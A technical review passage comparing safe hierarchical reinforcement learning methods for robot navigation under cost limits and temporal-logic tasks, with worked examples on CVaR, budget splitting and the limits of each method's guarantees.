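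Endless tasks are a harder test of safety, because the robot has more time to make a mistake. One task was to keep visiting blue and green without ever entering yellow or magenta. In runs ten times longer than those in training, GenZ-LTL had no violations on three letter tasks and violation rates of 3% to 7% on three zone tasks. DeepLTL's rates on the zone tasks were 13% to 39%, and GCRL-LTL's were 14% to 40%. A formula with "always" in it allows no risk of violation, but a 7% risk over 10,000 steps would grow to about 52% over 100,000 steps if the risk per step stayed the same.

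### The upper layer adds up the costs

GenZ-LTL has no budget. A budget on a whole trip is harder for the lower layer to enforce, because the total can't be determined from a single leg. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, leave enforcement to the upper layer. They considered letting both layers learn, but concluded that existing constrained methods could not meet either requirement. The upper layer would have to divide the budget between legs, and the lower layer would have to act well under any share it received.

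In their method, CoSHRL, the lower agent therefore ignores the limit and only estimates costs:

1. Train the agent to move between nearby points by the shortest path. For each pair of points, learn the distribution of the cost along the way.
2. Grow a tree of waypoints from the starting point. Sample a new point and connect it to the nearby waypoint that gives the shortest path from the start, provided that the cost of the whole path stays within the limit.
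3. If the new point offers any existing waypoint a shorter path within the limit, reconnect that waypoint through it.
4. Whenever the tree reaches the goal, store the path, then continue sampling in search of a better one.
5. Send the agent along the waypoints of the best path.

The limit appears only in the search, so the operator can change it without retraining the agent. But this means that only the search can keep the agent away from hazards. If a hazard lies between two waypoints, the agent goes straight through it unless the search places waypoints around it.

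CoSHRL limits the CVaR, or mean cost of the worst runs, which the search cannot find by adding the CVaRs of the legs. Suppose two legs each cost 0 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, independently of each other. The total cost is then 0 with probability 0.64, 5 with probability 0.32 and 10 with probability 0.04, so its mean is 2. The worst tenth of runs consists of the 4% that cost 10 and another 6% that cost 5, with a mean of

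(0.04 × 10 + 0.06 × 5) / 0.1 = 7.

Each leg costs 5 in a fifth of runs, so the mean cost of its worst tenth is 5. Adding the two means gives 10, which would be correct only if the worst tenth of both legs fell on the same runs. With a limit of 8, the search should accept this path, but a planner that added the separate figures would reject it. The difference grows with the number of legs; for ten such legs, the correct figure is about 22 and the sum is 50.

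CoSHRL therefore combines the distributions themselves by convolution and calculates the CVaR of the result. Costs are never negative, so a partial path that exceeds the limit cannot come back under it, and the search can safely discard that path.

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a maze with walls and two hazardous areas, where each step in a hazard added 1 to the cost. Two flat constrained methods, SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC, reached the goal on about 0% of runs, while CoSHRL reached it on nearly all. The length of the task explains much of this difference, because even an unconstrained goal-reaching agent succeeded on fewer than 20% of runs. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, CoSHRL exceeded the limit on 4%, 6% and 6% of runs, respectively.

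In a second test, each step in a hazard incurred a random cost of 0, 1 or 2. The limit was always 10, but the share of the worst runs it applied to varied.

| Worst runs covered by the limit | Their mean cost | Runs that cost more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 16% |
| 50% | 9.2 | 11% |
| 10% | 12.1 | 7% |

The strictest setting was the safest, and its average path was less than one step longer than that of the loosest. It was also the only setting that failed to meet its own limit. Lu and colleagues attribute this failure to the network, which represents a distribution by a fixed set of values and cuts off its long tail. In the two-leg example, a network that could represent values only up to 4 would record each cost of 5 as 4, and the mean of the worst tenth would appear to be 5.6 instead of 7.

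### Dividing a budget between legs

CoSHRL picks a route for an agent that has one fixed way of travelling each leg. If the agent could travel each leg more or less cautiously, the planner would also have to decide how much of the budget to give each leg. Hong and Williams (2022) solve this problem in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, for expected costs and a known transition function.

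In one example, a robot has to leave a burning six-room building as fast as possible while keeping its expected damage within a limit. Hallways are always open, but each door has a 10% chance of being locked, in which case the robot must go around. Each leg of the route has its own set of possible policies, but all the legs share the damage limit, so caution in one room leaves more of the limit for the others.

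Each leg counts against the limit by its expected damage multiplied by the probability that the robot needs that leg. Suppose the limit is 5, and the robot always walks to a door, then goes through it with probability 0.9 or takes a detour with probability 0.1. Allowances of 1 for the walk, 2 for the door and 22 for the detour use 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 5. A very dangerous detour can still meet the limit because the robot rarely takes it.

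Allowances can take any value in a range, so the planner cannot try every split. It uses branch and bound:

1. Start with one box that contains every possible split of the budget.
2. Find a lower bound on the travel time for any split in the box. To do this, plan each leg with the largest allowance in the box, but count only the smallest allowance against the limit.
3. Find an upper bound by combining actual policies for the legs and counting their actual costs. If they meet the limit, they form a usable plan.
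4. Cut the box with the lowest lower bound in half and repeat, until the best plan is close enough to the lowest bound.

Once step 3 has found a usable plan, the planner can stop early and still have that plan. If it solves each smaller problem exactly, it converges to the best deterministic plan. In tests with seven damage limits, Hong and Williams used a faster approximation and compared it with an exact solver that treated the building as a single problem of 18,644 states. Given half the exact solver's time, their method found plans at most 1.2% slower than the optimum.

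Searching over splits answers one of the earlier objections to running policies in sequence, but it requires a suitable policy for each split. Hong and Williams compute these policies from the known transition function. A learner would instead need a single policy that takes its budget as an input and stays within it.

They also require the distribution of places where one leg ends to match the distribution of places where the next one starts. The expected costs of the legs then add up correctly, even if the costs depend on each other.

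### Both layers share the work

Safe-Comp, a 2026 method by Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall, in *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, puts a safety mechanism in each layer. For every labelled region, the agent learns a direct policy that takes the shortest path and a safe policy that avoids all other labelled regions. The rest needs no further training:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton whose transitions are Boolean combinations of reach-avoid tasks.
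2. For each transition, combine the stored Q-functions into one direct and one safe policy.
3. Follow the direct policy from each state and check every next state. If a step would leave the permitted region or start a loop, take the safe policy's action instead.
4. Use Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the shortest route through all pairs of automaton state and environment state.

In a grid of nine rooms, the robot had to reach one corner without entering a region in another corner. The shortest permitted path had 25 steps, the safe policy took 30 and the combination took 28. On a longer task, the planner chose the better of two permitted regions to visit first and finished in 37 steps. Visiting the other region first would have taken at least 20 more.

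The abstract claims that the composition never violates safety rules, but the conditions for this are strict. The environment must be unchanged from training, actions must be deterministic, and the program must be able to check whether the next state is forbidden. Chen and colleagues also state that the combined policy is safe whenever the safe policy is itself safe and free of dead ends and loops. Under these conditions, one could check any route from start to finish before the robot moved, so the guarantee depends more on the check than on the learning.

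The guarantee fails if any condition fails. Suppose the direct policy takes ten steps along the edge of a forbidden region, and each step has a 5% chance of slipping into it. Every step passes a check on the intended next state, but the robot enters the region on about 40% of runs. A one-step check can also come too late for a robot that needs several steps to stop, like the one heading for a wall in the earlier example. This second problem doesn't arise in Safe-Comp's grids, where the robot can always stop at once.

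Chen and colleagues name a further exception. The safe policy learns to treat touching or overlapping regions as one, so it never learns to reach one of them while avoiding another. The operator has to lay out the labels to prevent this.

Safe-Comp's rule for "and" is another weak point, because it adds the two Q-functions, which ranks actions in the same order as averaging them. Suppose the two regions overlap only ten steps ahead, but part of one is one step to the robot's left and part of the other is one step to its right. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left scores 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and going straight ahead scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, so the robot turns away from the only place that satisfies both. The rule worked on the overlapping regions used in the published test. The experiments consist of single example routes, without failure rates or a comparison with other methods.

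Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train both layers, despite the difficulties that led CoSHRL to avoid this. In their method, ITES, the upper policy sets a new subgoal every few steps and the lower policy moves towards it. The lower policy trains partly on imagined runs in a learned model. These runs expose unsafe ways of reaching a safe subgoal, such as driving too fast.

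At first, the upper policy's only safeguard was a learned cost model, and it chose safe places behind obstacles, which the lower policy could reach only by a long detour. Gorbov and colleagues added a critic that predicts the total cost through the end of the run, and a multiplier that rises when this prediction exceeds the budget. The upper layer therefore handles the total cost itself and never assigns the lower layer a share of the budget. ITES stayed within its budget and succeeded more often than flat safe methods on long navigation and manipulation tasks. However, its upper layer is a trained network and does not accept formulas.

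### Planning on a map

The planner in *Comp-LTL* uses a map of the environment to predict where each learned policy will take the robot. The policies follow the minimum-violation semantics of Leahy and colleagues, under which the robot enters as few other labelled regions as possible.

The planner turns each region into a node and connects neighbouring regions. It labels each connection with the policies that should carry the robot across it, based on whether crossing brings the robot closer to the policy's target. If two neighbouring regions both contain label a, the policy for a might go to either. The planner then keeps that policy only on the connection to the nearer region, or removes it from both connections if it cannot determine which is nearer. It also merges equivalent branches and deletes moves that would leave the robot where it is. It then combines the graph with the formula's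 automaton and searches for a sequence of policies that satisfies the formula.

Any plan found this way is sound if the policies behave as the map predicts. But the planner may fail to find a plan that exists, because it discards every move whose result it cannot predict. It also minimises the number of policies in the sequence, which may not give the shortest path. In a video game with four test formulas, *Comp-LTL* entered no unwanted regions. The same planner with ordinary Boolean policies entered one, and reward machines, which train a new policy for each formula, entered three. Planning for a new formula took less than a tenth of a second, while training a reward machine took between 22 minutes and 8.5 hours. The base policies took 32% longer to train than ordinary ones.

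Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, also start from a map, but they measure how reliable each policy is. The map shows which rooms connect, and the planner has no model of what happens inside them. Their method has four steps:

1. Train policies that leave a room by a chosen exit without entering a bad state, and at the same time learn a simplified model of the room.
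2. Run the policies to estimate how far the simplified model's predictions are from what really happens, with 95% confidence.
3. Use the model to calculate each policy's discounted probability of success from each entrance.
4. Plan on the map, treating these values as the probabilities of getting from one room to the next.

Multiplying the values is correct because discount factors also multiply. If the robot crosses two rooms in three steps each, the product is γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶, the same as for one six-step trip. The planner has to track which door the robot entered by, because a policy that heads for the right-hand exit may succeed from one door and run into an obstacle from another.

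In training, the robot starts anywhere in the room, but in use it enters through a door. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the guarantees for each room carry over to the whole building if the training runs cover every state the robot will visit and the model accurately predicts where the robot will appear when it enters.

The guarantees are too loose to be useful at the measured error levels. The estimated model error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world and 0.32 to 0.48 in the video game Doom. The bound on the error in a policy's value is at least the model error divided by 1 − γ. Values lie between 0 and 1, but even with the lowest model error, 0.32, the bound exceeds 1 for any γ above 0.68, so direct measurements are more informative.

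| Environment | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |

The prediction was accurate in Doom but much too high in the grid worlds. Reusing the policies worked better. The same four policies, one for each direction, were used in every room. They still succeeded in more than half of runs when the grid grew from 9 rooms to 25, but almost always failed at 49 rooms.

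### What the lower layer has to report

To combine legs safely, a planner needs information from the learner about which goals it can reach, how the cost of reaching them is distributed, and which starting states this information holds for. The designs differ in how much of this they supply.

| Design | Reachable goals | Cost | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | learned value, with a time limit as a backup | predicted violation, no total | those similar to training |
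| CoSHRL | estimated path length to nearby points | full distribution | assumed to be any |
| Hong and Williams | calculated from a known model | expected cost for each allowance | exact distribution |
| Safe-Comp | path length | check on each next state | those with a valid safe path |
| *Comp-LTL* | predictable moves on the map | none | any mapped region |
| Delgrange and colleagues | success probability for each exit | none | a separate figure for each door |

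A standard constrained policy supplies much less: one goal and one expected cost, averaged over the starting states used in training.

Cost distributions are more useful to a planner than average costs because the planner can use them to check any of the usual types of limit. In the two-leg example, it can calculate a mean cost of 2, a mean of 7 over the worst tenth of outcomes, and a 36% chance of incurring any cost. An operator can then change the type of limit as well as its size.

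### What breaks the sum

The figure of 7 depends on the two legs being independent. Suppose the costs come from crowds, and both legs cost 5 on the busiest fifth of days and nothing on other days. Each leg has the same cost distribution as before, and the mean total is still 2. But the total is 10 on a fifth of days, so the worst-tenth mean is 10, and the path exceeds the limit of 8 that it appeared to meet under convolution. CoSHRL's tests do not reveal this problem, because the random costs in its maze were independent at every step.

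Adding the separate worst-tenth means is safe under any kind of dependence, since the CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs. But it would rule out the path on both busy and quiet days. If the robot can see how crowded the building is, it is better to include crowding in the state and report a separate distribution for each kind of day.

The cost of the second leg can also depend on where the first one ends, as in the earlier two-door example. Suppose the second leg costs 5 on 40% of runs from the west door and always 0 from the east door. A learner trained equally on both doors would estimate the probability of that cost at 20%. If the first leg always ends at the west door, the mean total is 3 instead of 2, and the worst-tenth mean is 9 instead of 7. Separate estimates for each door, as Delgrange and colleagues use, would reveal this error. The problem is worse for a state that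 never occurred in training, because the learner still produces an estimate and the planner cannot distinguish it from one based on training data.

Even in familiar states, small errors in the estimates affect the worst runs most. If the true probability of a cost of 5 is 25% on each leg instead of 20%, the mean rises from 2 to 2.5 and the worst-tenth mean from 7 to 8.1. A search tends to make such errors worse because it compares many paths and keeps short ones that appear to meet the limit, which favours paths through hazards whose costs the learner has underestimated. The operator should therefore measure the cost of the chosen path in fresh runs, since the estimates used to select it are likely to be too low.

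Finally, a planner that picks subgoals one at a time can choose badly even if it adds the costs correctly. GenZ-LTL scores each candidate subgoal only on the leg that leads to it. If the formula allows either of two regions before C, the robot may go to the nearer one and be unable to reach C from there. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can report failure on a formula that the robot could have satisfied.

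CoSHRL plans the whole path but has a similar weakness, because it stores only the shortest permitted path to each waypoint. Suppose two hazards lie between the start and the goal, and the limit allows the robot to cross only one of them. Crossing either hazard takes 10 steps. The detour takes 12 steps around the first and 30 around the second. The search reaches the midpoint by crossing the first hazard, then has to go around the second, for a total of 40 steps. The best path goes around the first hazard and crosses the second, which takes 22 steps. This example is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' proof that their search approaches the best permitted path as it samples more waypoints. A search that also stored the path around the first hazard would find the better route, but it would have to keep several paths for every waypoint.
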